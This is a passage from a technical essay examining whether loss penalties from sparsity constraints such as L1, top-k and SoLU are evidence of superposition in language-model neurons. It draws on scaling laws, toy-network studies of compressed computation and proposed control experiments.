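The larger models were also sparser. With the same λ, the average number of active neurons fell from 39 in the smallest model to 24 in the largest. Szatkowski and colleagues found that larger models tolerate more deletion. They also found that the activations of larger models occupy a smaller share of the available dimensions, which suggests more redundancy.

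Accuracy is too imprecise to show that the sparse models lost nothing. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, scores on individual tasks moved by as much as 1.8 points in either direction. On CommonsenseQA, one of the seven tasks, every model scored around 20%, which is what guessing among five answers would achieve. The dense 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 1.8 points higher than the dense one-billion-parameter model, even though it was also trained on 50% more text. If the L1 penalty had made the model effectively a fifth smaller, we would expect it to lose about a point, which differences between tasks could easily hide.

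Accuracy did fall noticeably with a slightly stronger penalty. The main text reports essentially no drop for λ up to 1.5 times the recommended value, but the appendix lists 44.8% accuracy at that setting, 1.5 points below the dense model. These models use gated MLP layers, which multiply each ReLU output by a second number computed from the input. In models with ordinary ungated layers, accuracy fell by 0.1 points at the recommended λ and by 1.9 points at the higher one.

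An L1 penalty also lets the number of active neurons vary between tokens. In the model that averaged 29 active neurons, the maximum in a layer was often more than ten times the mean. Words that carry a lot of information about a passage, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", activated the most neurons, while fragments that make the next token easy to predict, such as "doesn", activated the fewest. Even under the strongest penalty, a small share of tokens activated several hundred neurons. If predicting well after a particular token takes many neurons, either to hold overlapping features or to add up many weak cues, an L1 model can still use them. A top-k rule with k = 29 would prevent this and might well increase the loss more.

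Part of the sparsity doesn't raise the loss, because ordinary training produces it. *BitSparse* reports that the share of zeros in Nemotron-H-8B averaged about 93% and was at least 91.7% in each of 256 batches of text. In the paper's smaller model, the share started at about half and rose during training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had 84% of its neurons inactive without a sparsity penalty, so the 1.9% increase in loss comes from raising that share from 84% to 99.5%.

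### From loss to model size

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors). A constrained model of size N therefore performs like a dense model of size

N_eff = N × (L_dense / L_sparse)^(1/0.076)

The exponent 1/0.076 is about 13, so small differences in loss correspond to large differences in model size. A loss 2% higher corresponds to a model 23% smaller. SoLU's 30–50% reduction in size corresponds to a loss 2.7–5.4% higher.

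The size of the penalty also depends on the baseline. SoLU's baseline used GeLU, while the L1 models' baseline used ReLU. The L1 experiments also included a dense model with SiLU, which is smooth like GeLU, and it reached a loss of 2.240 nats.

| Constraint | Dense baseline | Increase in loss | Equivalent reduction in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, 29 neurons active | ReLU | 1.9% | 22% |
| L1, 29 neurons active | SiLU | 2.5% | 28% |
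| SoLU alone | GeLU | 2.7–5.4% | 30–50% |

The "negligible" penalty, measured against a smooth baseline, is just below the bottom of SoLU's range. The descriptions differ mainly because one team reported a change in loss and the other a change in model size. If a 30% penalty is evidence that a model relied on superposition, a 28% penalty is nearly as strong evidence, and the same objections apply to both.

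The exponent of 0.076 dates from 2020, and later scaling laws have a different form. Kaplan and colleagues' formula implies that loss would approach zero in a large enough model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* instead fitted

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where D is the number of training tokens and 1.69 is the estimated entropy of the text. Here, only the middle term depends on model size. For 1.5 billion parameters it is about 0.31 nats, and a penalty of 0.042 nats increases it by 14%, which is equivalent to making the model 31% smaller. The older formula gave 22%. The constants depend on the text and on how it is divided into tokens, so these numbers are only a guide.

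With the later formula, the same penalty in nats corresponds to a greater reduction in larger models.

| Parameters | Part of the loss that depends on size | Reduction in size equivalent to 0.042 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.45 nats | 23% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.31 nats | 31% |
| 10 billion | 0.16 nats | 49% |
| 50 billion | 0.09 nats | 66% |

This offers a simple explanation for why SoLU alone reduced effective size more in larger models. If SoLU raised the loss by the same amount at every size, the reduction would still grow with model size, because each extra parameter improves a large model's loss by less. Kaplan and colleagues' formula also predicts this trend, though a weaker one. If the loss increase is constant, the trend would not be evidence that larger models rely more on superposition. Checking this would require the SoLU-only losses in nats.

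The two formulas fit the data more similarly than their exponents suggest. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares the exponents relating loss to training compute, 0.057 and 0.155–0.178, and attributes most of the difference to the form of the equation, the range of model sizes, and whether compute includes the embeddings. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds that nearly all studies get a compute exponent of about 0.05 if they leave out the irreducible term. The older formula can therefore fit a limited range of sizes well, but it predicts poorly outside that range.

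The conversion also depends on the amount of training text. Across hundreds of training runs, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (*Skaling*, 2026) found that extra parameters lower the loss more when there is more data. A given penalty in nats is therefore equivalent to a smaller reduction in size if both models train for longer. They also used fitted formulas to predict the losses of runs left out of the fit. Within the range of the data, the formula with separate terms for size and data was off by about 0.8% on average, and their own by 0.3–0.4%. Errors of this size matter when the whole penalty is 1.9%, so it is safer to train dense baselines of several sizes on the same text and interpolate between them.

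### Compensating with width

If superposition lets a layer make do with too few neurons, a layer that cannot use it should catch up when it gets more. *Sparse Transformer* offers the most systematic evidence on this. Its 35 models combine seven MLP widths, from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer, with limits of 8, 16, 32 or 64 active neurons, or no limit. Each trained on about 4.9 billion tokens. The researchers summarise the losses with the formula

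L = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × k^−0.015

where M is the number of neurons divided by 256, the size of the residual stream. Tightening the limit from 64 active neurons to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, an increase of about 3%. Making the layer 2.3 times as wide cancels this, since 2.3^0.038 is also about 1.03.

These numbers are rough. Combining the ends of the 95% confidence intervals for the two exponents gives anything from 1.9 to 3 times the width. For the paper's main model, with 8,192 neurons and k = 8, the formula predicts a loss of 1.441 nats, but the measured loss was 1.466. This 1.7% error is more than half the effect of lowering k from 64 to 8. The team trained one model per combination, all with the same random seed, so the grid does not show how much the losses vary by chance. Dead neurons also reduce the benefit of width, and not only at k = 8. In layers of 16,384 neurons, 15.7% were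 dead at k = 16.

The factor of 2.3 is also measured from a model that is already very sparse. The main top-8 model performs only as well as a dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth of its own width. Excluding embeddings, the top-8 model has about 22.3 million parameters and the dense one about 3.9 million, so by the measure used for SoLU, it performs like a dense model 82% smaller.

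Part of that 82% may come from the sparse model's unusual shape. Kaplan and colleagues found that, within limits, a transformer's shape matters little for a given number of parameters, but this model's MLP layers are 32 times as wide as the residual stream, far from the usual four. A dense model of that shape might also perform like a smaller model with better proportions. The number of active neurons also understates the sparse model's computation. It uses only eight per layer, but finding the eight largest activations requires computing all 8,192, which takes about four times as many multiplications as running the entire dense layer of 1,024.

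Whether more neurons remove the penalty therefore depends on the baseline. They removed it relative to a dense model one-eighth as wide, but at any given width, the loss was still lower when more neurons could be active. If the eightfold ratio held for wider layers, matching a dense layer of 8,192 neurons would take a layer of 65,536 neurons with k = 8, four times as wide as the widest layer the team trained.

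If the loss penalty from a strict limit comes from having too few neurons for the features, it should shrink once layers are wide enough to have neurons for every feature. A penalty that stayed at 3% up to 16,384 neurons would be some evidence against superposition as the cause. The fitted formula can't be used to test this, because it assumes the same percentage penalty at every width.

The researchers justify that form by noting that the table of losses is close to a product of one number for each width and one for each k, with a largest singular value of 7.91 and a second of only 0.08. But the losses differ so little from each other that almost any pattern would pass this test. A second singular value of 0.08 means that a typical entry differs from the product by about 1%, which is about as much as the loss changes when k doubles. The effect of k could therefore vary considerably with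 width and barely worsen the fit. The individual losses, with several seeds for each, would be more useful than the formula.

### A dense layer that imitates a sparse one

The paper's experiment, which trained a dense layer to imitate a top-8 layer, supports the superposition account of this trade-off. One of the dense neurons drew mainly on four unrelated sparse neurons. Those neurons promote, among other things, words for body parts after "own", verbs after "they", and expressions of time after "upon".

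The headline figure, that each dense neuron corresponds to about 150 sparse ones, is weaker evidence than it looks because it follows almost automatically from the finding that each sparse neuron corresponds to about 20 dense ones. There are eight times as many sparse neurons as dense ones, so each dense neuron must correspond to about 8 × 20 = 160 sparse ones.

The figure of 20 may be too high. To link the two layers, the researchers measured how active each dense neuron was, on average, while a given sparse neuron was active. Seven other sparse neurons are usually active at the same time, so the average also includes dense neurons that respond only to those. This also affects the paper's finding that sparse neurons which are often active together correspond to similar groups of dense neurons. Two sparse neurons that were always active together would have identical averages even if the dense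 layer represented them separately.

A comparison of weights gives better evidence of sharing and suggests that the dense neurons are mixtures of sparse ones. For each dense neuron, the team averaged the weight vectors of the sparse neurons linked to it, counting stronger links more. This average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's own weights, compared with 0.15 when the team shuffled the links.

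It is less clear how many of the 8,192 sparse neurons the dense layer preserved. Squared error gives little weight to rarely active neurons, so the dense layer could have dropped many of them and still reached its low error of about 8%. Some of those neurons might matter for predicting particular words.

The experiment is good evidence that a dense layer can use superposition to do most of what a wider sparse layer does, but ordinary training may not produce such a dense layer. The imitating layer had to reproduce the output of a network whose computation was already divided among thousands of specialised neurons. A dense model trained directly on stories might reach the same loss with quite different features.

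### A much more expensive bottleneck

The penalty can be large even when a model has a vast number of units to choose from. Mack and colleagues estimate that their ParityTransformer, which puts a sparse layer before each MLP layer, takes 8 to 14 times as long to train as a dense transformer of similar ability. Most of this comes from the extra tokens it needs. The larger model needs 6.7 times as many tokens and takes 1.22 times as long to process each one, so training takes about 8 times as long. For the smaller model, the factors are 9.4 and 1.47, which multiply to about 14. The paper gives the whole range of 8 to 14 for the larger model, but the range seems to cover both sizes.

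The larger ParityTransformer reached a loss of 2.808 nats after training on 20 billion tokens, and the dense model reached 2.828 after 3 billion. By the formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, another 17 billion tokens would have lowered the dense model's loss by about 0.38 nats. If both models had trained on the same amount of text, the penalty would therefore be roughly 0.36 nats, more than eight times the penalty from L1.

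Very little of that penalty can come from giving up superposition in MLP neurons, because the architecture does not restrict them. The sparse layer limits what each MLP layer can read, but not how many neurons it uses. Even the features in the sparse layer overlap by design. With a residual stream of 1,024 numbers, the method can generate about a million feature directions, and it guarantees only that no two have an inner product above about 0.06.

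The large penalty could have other causes. The feature directions are fixed before training, so the model has to adapt to them instead of learning its own. The limit on active features may also discard information that the MLP layer could have used. Training models that learn their own directions under the same limit would help show which cause matters more.

### Why extra width fits more than one explanation

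The superposition account of the width results is that a dense layer of 1,024 neurons represents several thousand features by having them share neurons. Sharing would raise the loss under the top-8 rule, so the layer would need closer to one neuron per feature, and 8,192 neurons would be enough.

But a layer can also use extra neurons to get around a limit on activity, even if the original layer had no superposition. Suppose a dense layer has four features, A, B, C and D, each on half the time and each with its own neuron. All four neurons are sometimes active. With a limit of two, the layer would often lose information, but it can avoid this with six neurons. For A and B, which take the values a and b, it uses three:

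ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), ReLU(a + b − 1)

The first neuron is active when only A is on, the second when only B is on, and the third when both are on. The third neuron outputs the sum of A's and B's output vectors, so the layer's output is the same as before. Three more neurons do the same for C and D. At most two of the six neurons are active at once.

| Most neurons active at once | Neurons needed |
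|---|---|
| 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 15 |

With a limit of one, the layer needs a neuron for each of the 15 combinations in which at least one feature is on. In both cases, the limit would raise the loss if the layer were not widened, and widening it would remove the penalty completely. An experimenter who saw only the losses could easily conclude that the four neurons had been representing 15 features in superposition.

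Width could also help if the problem were that sparse models are harder to train. A wider layer starts with more randomly initialized neurons, so it is more likely that at least one already responds to a given useful feature strongly enough to enter the top k and receive gradients.

The neurons of a wide sparse model might help distinguish the first two explanations. If the dense layer was packing many rare features, the extra neurons should each represent a separate, rare feature. If the limit forced the layer to replace sums with combinations, many of the extra neurons should respond to common features occurring together. The 20 neurons described in *Sparse Transformer* include examples that look like both kinds. Some respond to loud noises, stones or throwing. Others respond to a common word in a particular context, such as "listen" after a negation, "from" in phrases like "tired from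 playing", or "in" when a character notices something nearby.

The count of the second kind depends on the definition of a feature. Suppose a dense layer has one neuron for "listen" and another for negation, and both are active for "did not listen". If "did not listen" is two features occurring together, the layer has two features on two neurons and no superposition. If it is a separate feature, the layer has three features on two neurons, and the third feature's direction overlaps with the other two.

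Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition doesn't determine whether "did not listen" is a feature, because a large network with a top-8 rule might well have a neuron for it, while a large dense network might not need one. For features like this, the superposition and expressivity accounts disagree partly about which large network the definition refers to.

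## Tests on small models whose features are known

In a toy network, unlike in a language model, the experimenter chooses the number of features and how often each is on, and can sometimes calculate the lowest loss any weights could reach. The loss was still misleading in the best-known example, even though this knowledge should make it easy to tell whether a low loss depends on superposition.

### A low loss without superposition

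*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) tested a method for decomposing networks on one meant to compute more functions than it had neurons. The network had 50 ReLU neurons and 100 inputs, and for each input x it had to output x + ReLU(x). Each input was nonzero about 1% of the time, with a value between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix mapped the inputs to a residual stream of 1,000 numbers, and its transpose mapped the stream back to 100 outputs. The stream was intended to supply x, and the neurons ReLU(x).

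Without superposition, the network could give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the rest. An ignored input adds an average squared error of 1/6 when it is on, so the average over all 100 inputs would be 0.083. The trained network's error was about 0.06, and it treated all 100 inputs similarly, using several neurons for each. This looked like computation in superposition, but Braun and colleagues suspected that their solution depended less on the inputs being rare than superposition should. They called it "compressed computation" to distinguish it from computation in superposition.

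Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to the labels. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only nearly perpendicular, so the residual stream returned each input mixed with a little of the others. The neurons had to correct this as well, which means that they were really learning

ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a "mixing matrix" whose off-diagonal entries are typically about 0.03 in size. When the team removed M, the trained network no longer beat 0.083 on rare inputs. When they used random matrices of increasing size instead, the loss fell steadily until the entries reached about 0.03, and then rose again.

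Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the clean task had a superposed solution that gradient descent could find only with the mixing term M present. They took weights trained with M and continued training them on labels without it. The loss immediately returned to 0.083, whereas it should have stayed low if the weights had contained a good solution to the clean task.

It may seem odd that an extra task lowered the loss. When a single positive input is on, the outputs are proportional to one column of a 100 × 100 matrix, and with 50 neurons this matrix has a rank of at most 50. On clean labels it has to approximate the identity matrix. Every direction then matters equally, and the best approximation of rank 50 gives a loss of exactly 0.083. The mixing term makes some directions larger than others, so the network can reproduce the 50 largest and lose less on the rest. If M is random and symmetric,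 with entries of standard deviation σ, and the neurons ignore negative inputs, the loss is roughly

0.083 − 1.4σ + 25σ²

This is lowest at σ = 0.028, where it is 0.063, close to the observed minimum. The trained weights fit this account, since each neuron read from and wrote to directions that lay mostly among the 50 largest. A network built from M alone, without training, also beat 0.083 but did not match the trained one.

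The baseline of 0.083 was therefore correct for a different task from the one the network was given. The rank argument also rules out any benefit from superposition on the clean task when only one input is on at a time. A network could share its neurons among all 100 inputs, but its squared error would be no lower than if it ignored half of the inputs.

### Changing the loss function

This limit applies to squared error. An error of 1 on one output and errors of 0.5 on four outputs have the same sum of squares, but the sum of fourth powers is 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. A loss based on fourth powers therefore favours a network that computes every function with a small error over one that computes half of them correctly and ignores the rest.

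Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a 50-neuron network with a fourth-power loss, and it appeared to learn all 100 functions. They removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixing term, and turned each input on 2% of the time. When trained with squared error instead, the same network computed half the functions and ignored the rest. Ignoring half the functions gives a fourth-power loss about 28 times as high. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also gave solutions that spread the error evenly, so the result does not depend on using an exponent of 4.

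Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. To check that the choice of neurons identified the input, the researchers copied the activations for one input onto the neurons belonging to another. In every case, the largest output switched to the second input. They also replaced all the weights using just three values: one for neurons that belong to an input, another for neurons that don't, and a single scale for the readout. This raised the loss by only 13%. Because the model had no mixing term to exploit and its mechanism is known, these results are much better evidence of computation in superposition than the original low loss.

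In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found the same contrast in 400 small networks. They calculated how many features could be active at once before a weighted sum of the neurons stopped reliably detecting the worst-represented feature.

| Weights | 50 neurons | 400 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on squared error | at most 1 | 1 |
| Random, untrained | 3 | 8 |
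| Trained on the fourth power | 4 | 10 |

The random weights did nearly as well as the best trained ones, so overlapping directions that look well arranged are weak evidence that training arranged them.

For a language model, it matters which of these losses cross-entropy resembles. In Bricken and colleagues' four-feature calculation, sharing a neuron between features lowered cross-entropy but left squared error unchanged. This is a reason to expect more sharing in language models than in the squared-error networks, but the calculation had only one neuron and no superposition.

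### Computing every pair

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, tested whether training finds anything like the constructions that theorists have proposed for computing in superposition. He used Hänni and colleagues' task of detecting which pairs of inputs are on together. The model had 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and 1,000 neurons to compute all 4,950 pairs. A second set of weights read the answers from the neurons.

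The network learned to do this with dense connections, rather than the sparse ones of the theoretical construction. Each neuron was connected to all 100 inputs, and each connection had one of two weights, apparently at random. Typical weights were 0.1 for about three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the others. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, one for each pair of weights. Their activations are as follows, with a constant of 0.05 added before the ReLU and the third active input ignored:

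| Inputs on | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | Both −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last groups, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the neurons in each group. Newgas estimates that the variance of this noise grows with the square of the number of active inputs and is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. In his experiments, the solution began to fail when ten inputs were active, especially if the network had no more neurons than inputs.

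With 4,950 neurons, the network could have given each pair its own neuron and made no errors, but it still spread every computation across the whole layer, so the pairs shared neurons. Weight decay probably contributed, because it penalises the squares of the weights, which makes the penalty on ten weights of 0.1 a tenth of the penalty on one weight of 1.

With the typical weights above and three inputs on, a neuron is active mainly when all three inputs have weight 0.1, as they do for about 42% of neurons. A top-8 sparsity rule would therefore force the network to reorganise completely, even if it had a neuron for every pair. If training handled this reorganisation badly, there would be a loss penalty even without superposition.

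Newgas also gave equal total weight in the loss to pairs with both inputs on, pairs with one on and pairs with neither on, because otherwise the thousands of pairs that are off would dominate. With this weighting, small false readings add little to the loss, which favours sharing. He justifies it by treating the readout as a stand-in for the rest of a larger network, but here too the benefit of superposition depends on how the experimenter scores errors. Freezing the first layer at random values gave a similar pattern of readout weights, so the readout may do much of the computation.

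### How the benefit depends on feature sparsity

Superposition should help more when features are rare, and theory can make this prediction more precise. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) analysed networks that compress n features into d numbers and then reconstruct them. The reconstruction ends with a nonlinearity that raises each value to an odd power m. Each feature is on with probability p, and n is greater than d^m.

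They compared the squared error of the best network with that of a network that always outputs zero. If the feature directions are perpendicular, the best network reduces the error by an amount proportional to pd. If the directions overlap and the feature values follow a suitably regular distribution, the reduction lies between min(pd^m, dp^(1/m)) and min(pd^m, d), ignoring constant factors. The following comparison uses d = 10 and m = 3.

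| Probability that a feature is on | Reduction without superposition | Reduction with superposition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.2 to 10 | 22 to 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4.6 to 10 | 4.6 to 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The ratio is highest for rare features and falls to 1 when every feature is always on. The hidden constants make the individual numbers unreliable, so only the trend is informative. The absolute benefit, by contrast, is small for very rare features because there is little error to remove. It grows as features become more common, then disappears when they are always on.

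The two-feature example from Shi and colleagues has the same shape without any hidden constants. Dropping a feature gives an error of p, and superposition lowers it to 2p². The reduction is 0.0098 at p = 0.01, peaks at 0.125 when p = 0.25, and is zero at p = 0.5. As a share of p, it falls steadily from 98% at p = 0.01 to 50% at p = 0.25. An experimenter who plotted the raw reduction could conclude that superposition matters less for rare features, so it is better to divide the loss by p.

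Both results depend on a nonlinearity after the compressed layer. Shi and colleagues show that a linear decoder can explain at most half the variance of their two features, however rare they are, whereas a ReLU decoder explains 99% at p = 0.01. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner likewise find that without the nonlinearity, the best reduction is only proportional to pd, as it is without superposition. The same limitation applied to the 50-neuron network on clean labels, because its outputs were a linear function of its neurons.

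These bounds apply to storing features, not computing new ones, and they describe what the best possible weights can achieve. The proof for very rare features uses an intricate arrangement of directions, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that gradient descent finds anything so structured.

### A two-by-two design

The compressed-computation and Universal-AND studies did not compare sparse networks with dense ones. A similar experiment could do so by training four kinds of network on a task like theirs, with more or fewer features than neurons, and with or without a sparsity constraint. The following losses, for a layer of 50 neurons, are invented for illustration.

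| Number of features | Loss without constraint | Loss with constraint | Loss penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

With 40 features, each could have its own neuron, so superposition is unnecessary. The penalty of 0.22 must come from something else, such as lost expressivity or harder training. If those effects are the same size with 200 features, they account for 0.22 of the 0.30 penalty, leaving 0.08 attributable to superposition. An experimenter who trained only the networks with 200 features might have attributed all 0.30 to superposition.

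Because the feature directions are known, the experimenter could also check whether the constraint had worked by calculating the measures of superposition that fail on language models for all four networks. If superposition survived in the constrained network with 200 features, the 0.08 would understate the value of superposition. Where the best attainable loss can be calculated, as it was for the 50-neuron network, the experimenter can also see how much of a penalty comes from poor training.

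An unconstrained network with more features than neurons doesn't necessarily use superposition. *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* describes a network with six neurons that had to recognise the names of eight athletes. It could have done this by having each neuron respond to several athletes and combining the neurons' outputs, and some of its neurons did work this way. Others gave each first name a number and the matching last name its negative, so the sum was zero only for a real athlete. Two neurons are enough to detect whether the sum is above or below zero, for any number of athletes who share no names. At most one of them is active at a time, so even a top-1 rule would not change the result.

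The design's main flaw is that changing the number of features also changes the task. If each feature is on 5% of the time, an average of two are on in the 40-feature task and ten in the 200-feature task. A top-5 rule would leave room for every active feature on nearly 99% of inputs in the smaller task, but on only about 6% in the larger one. The rule would therefore do more damage in the larger task even if neither network used superposition, so the difference of 0.08 could come entirely from lost expressivity.

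One remedy is to turn each of the 200 features on only 1% of the time, so that an average of two are on in both tasks. But each feature then appears in a fifth as many examples, and the constrained network may have more trouble learning it. Training on five times as many examples would roughly compensate. Another option is to keep the task the same and change the number of neurons. This avoids comparing two tasks, but extra width can also reduce the penalty for reasons unrelated to superposition.

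### Varying feature sparsity instead

The experimenter could instead keep 200 features and 50 neurons and change only how often the features are on. The network then has to compute the same functions each time, and the explanations predict different trends in the loss penalty divided by p.

| Source of the penalty | Trend as features become rarer |
|---|---|
| Loss of superposition | rises, then levels off |
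| Lost expressivity | falls, because fewer features are on at once |
| Harder training | may rise, because each feature gives fewer examples |

This test separates superposition from lost expressivity better than the two-by-two design does, because superposition and lost expressivity change the penalty in opposite directions. It separates superposition from harder training only if each feature appears equally often during training. Bhagat and colleagues partly met this condition by training every model on 10,000 non-empty batches, however rare the inputs were.

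Combining the two designs would give a stronger test. Suppose the difference between 200 and 40 features is 0.08 when features are rare. If superposition causes the difference, it should shrink towards zero as features become common, because sharing neurons then no longer lowers the unconstrained network's loss. If the difference grows, lost expressivity is the more likely cause. The experiment also needs a task on which superposition can help. With squared error and a linear readout, superposition could offer no benefit, and the experiment would then find no effect from removing it. A second nonlinear layer or a cross-entropy loss would make the task more like a language model's.

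### How far the results carry over

Toy experiments are most useful for testing whether a loss penalty implies superposition. If a constraint causes a large loss penalty in a network known to have no superposition, then a penalty alone cannot establish superposition in a language model. One clear counterexample is enough, even from a small network. Toy experiments can also show that a proposed mechanism is possible, as the fourth-power network did for computation in superposition.

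The size of an effect carries over to language models much less well. In most of these tasks, the features are independent, equally important and equally common, whereas features of language differ enormously in frequency and often occur together, so a language model may share neurons among some and not others. A toy network also has only one or two layers, while a transformer can filter out interference at many later nonlinearities, which could make superposition more valuable. If 0.08 of a toy penalty of 0.30 came from superposition, we could not conclude that about a quarter of SoLU's penalty did too.

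An experimenter also can't run either design directly on ordinary text, because they can't set how many features it has or how often each is on. Artificial text would be a useful intermediate step. The experimenter could write a grammar with a known list of facts and contexts, give them the uneven frequencies of real language, and train small transformers with cross-entropy on the text it generates. Some uncertainty would remain, because a transformer might represent combinations of facts that were not on the list.

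## Controls that would separate the explanations in a language model

With ordinary text, researchers can still change the constraint, the training, or the way they break down the loss. Six such controls would help separate superposition, lost expressivity and harder training as causes of a loss penalty. No published study appears to have run all six on a sparse transformer, but several have run some of them, usually to make training cheaper.

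### Replacing the LayerNorm with a single gain

Elhage and colleagues put a LayerNorm after SoLU. It raised the overall scale of the outputs, but it also rescaled each token separately, which could revive suppressed features. Multiplying the layer's output on every token by a single learned number g would only raise the scale. If SoLU makes one feature's vector seven times as long as another's, it stays seven times as long whatever the value of g.

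If SoLU's small outputs made training harder, a fixed gain should remove most of the loss penalty. If the penalty came from suppressing superposition, it should remain. It should also remain if it came from lost expressivity, because no fixed gain suits both a token with 20 active features and one with 40. The control can therefore test whether harder training explains the penalty, but it can't distinguish between the other two explanations.

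If adding the gain g reduces the loss penalty, the improvement must come from better training. The gain doesn't change the best attainable loss, because multiplying W_out by g gives the same network without the gain.

A failure to recover would be harder to interpret, because the right gain changes during training. A layer of 8,192 neurons needs a gain g of about 1,450 at the start, but once a few neurons dominate, the same gain would turn an output of 15 into more than 20,000. If Adam moves g by 0.001 per step, g can hardly fall during a whole training run. Learning the logarithm of g is better, since g could then fall from 1,450 to 1 in about 7,300 steps. Dividing by the root-mean-square output over a whole batch would be safer still, because the scale would adjust automatically, but all tokens in the batch would share one factor.

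This control seems to have been proposed but not run. The closest experiment is in *NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021), which added several normalisation steps to ordinary transformers, including a LayerNorm after the MLP's activation function. Replacing that LayerNorm with GeGLU, a gated layer that scales activations without normalising them, made a 125-million-parameter model perform worse. But GeGLU multiplies each neuron's activation by its own input-dependent number, and the model had no sparsity constraint, so the result is weak evidence about a fixed gain after SoLU.

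They also found that a LayerNorm without the mean subtraction worked equally well. This version would be worth trying after SoLU, because subtracting the mean turns an exactly even signal into zeros. If SoLU models depend on evenly spread features, they should do better without the subtraction. Equal performance would be less informative, since a network can avoid the problem by making its signals slightly uneven.

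### Adding the LayerNorm to the dense baseline

Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU with an extra LayerNorm to GeLU without one. A fair comparison needs the loss for each activation function both with and without the extra LayerNorm. They did train a 16-layer GeLU model with it, but published only that model's neuron ratings. They presumably recorded the loss too, and publishing it might be enough to complete the comparison between the two models with the extra LayerNorm at that size.

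If the LayerNorm lowers GeLU's loss as much as SoLU's, the recovery needs no explanation specific to SoLU. If it lowers SoLU's loss far more, it must be compensating for some effect of SoLU. That effect could be suppressed superposition, small outputs or lost expressivity, and this control cannot distinguish between them.

Shleifer and colleagues provide an estimate for the dense half. Their 125-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 15.88 with all their additions, and 16.14 with only the LayerNorm after the activation function removed, a loss difference of 0.016 nats. That LayerNorm helps about as much as making the model 8% larger, according to the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues.

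At this level of loss, a 30–50% reduction in effective size raises the loss by about 0.075 to 0.15 nats. A general benefit of 0.016 nats would therefore account for only a tenth to a fifth of SoLU's recovery, so most of the recovery probably needs an explanation specific to SoLU. However, SoLU with a LayerNorm may not have fully caught up with GeLU, because the GeLU baseline it matched had no LayerNorm. If a LayerNorm would also have increased GeLU's effective size by 8%, SoLU still performs like a model about 7% smaller. These figures are rough because they come from single runs of a small model that also had other additions.

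Shleifer and colleagues explain the benefit without invoking superposition. They say that in transformers that normalise the input to each layer, early layers receive much larger gradients than late ones, and that the added operations bring the gradient sizes closer together. Tuning the baseline had an even larger effect than the LayerNorm. Raising its learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 lowered perplexity from 16.80 to 16.37, or by 0.026 nats.

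The control could mislead if the LayerNorm changes how a dense model arranges its features, since the new baseline might then contain a different amount of superposition from the old one. This is plausible because raters found the neurons of the 16-layer GeLU model easier to interpret with the LayerNorm than without it.

### Training the constrained model better

Researchers can retune the constrained model, train it for longer, introduce the constraint gradually, or start from the weights of a trained dense model. The penalty should then shrink towards zero if harder training caused it, but level off above zero if the cause was superposition or lost expressivity. Researchers have tried parts of this control on ReLU and L1 models, with opposite results, but not on SoLU alone.

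A useful first check is whether the penalty depends on the limit at all. Takahashi and colleagues varied this limit, k, in an eight-layer model with 1,024-entry hidden states and two dense final layers.

| Entries kept | Perplexity | Loss penalty in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18.75 | 0.245 |
| 64 | 16.13 | 0.095 |
| 256 | 15.89 | 0.080 |
| 512 | 15.81 | 0.075 |
| Dense baseline | 14.67 | none |

Nearly four-fifths of the penalty at k = 64 remains when half the entries can be active, so a tight limit cannot be the cause of that part. The activation function is a likely cause, because the top-k layers apply a nonlinearity such as ReLU to hidden states where an ordinary transformer applies none. An otherwise identical model with k = 1,024 would be a better baseline for measuring the effect of the limit.

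When researchers introduce the constraint gradually, the timing may matter. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) followed three kinds of transformer, each with about 100 million parameters, in *Exploring the Benefit of Activation Sparsity in Pre-training*. About half the MLP activations were zero at first, and about 90% were after 20,000 steps. The groups of neurons that tended to be active together took about 50,000 steps to become fairly stable. The phased L1 penalty in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* reached full strength after 10,000 steps, which may have been before such groups had stabilized, so starting the penalty later would be a stronger test.

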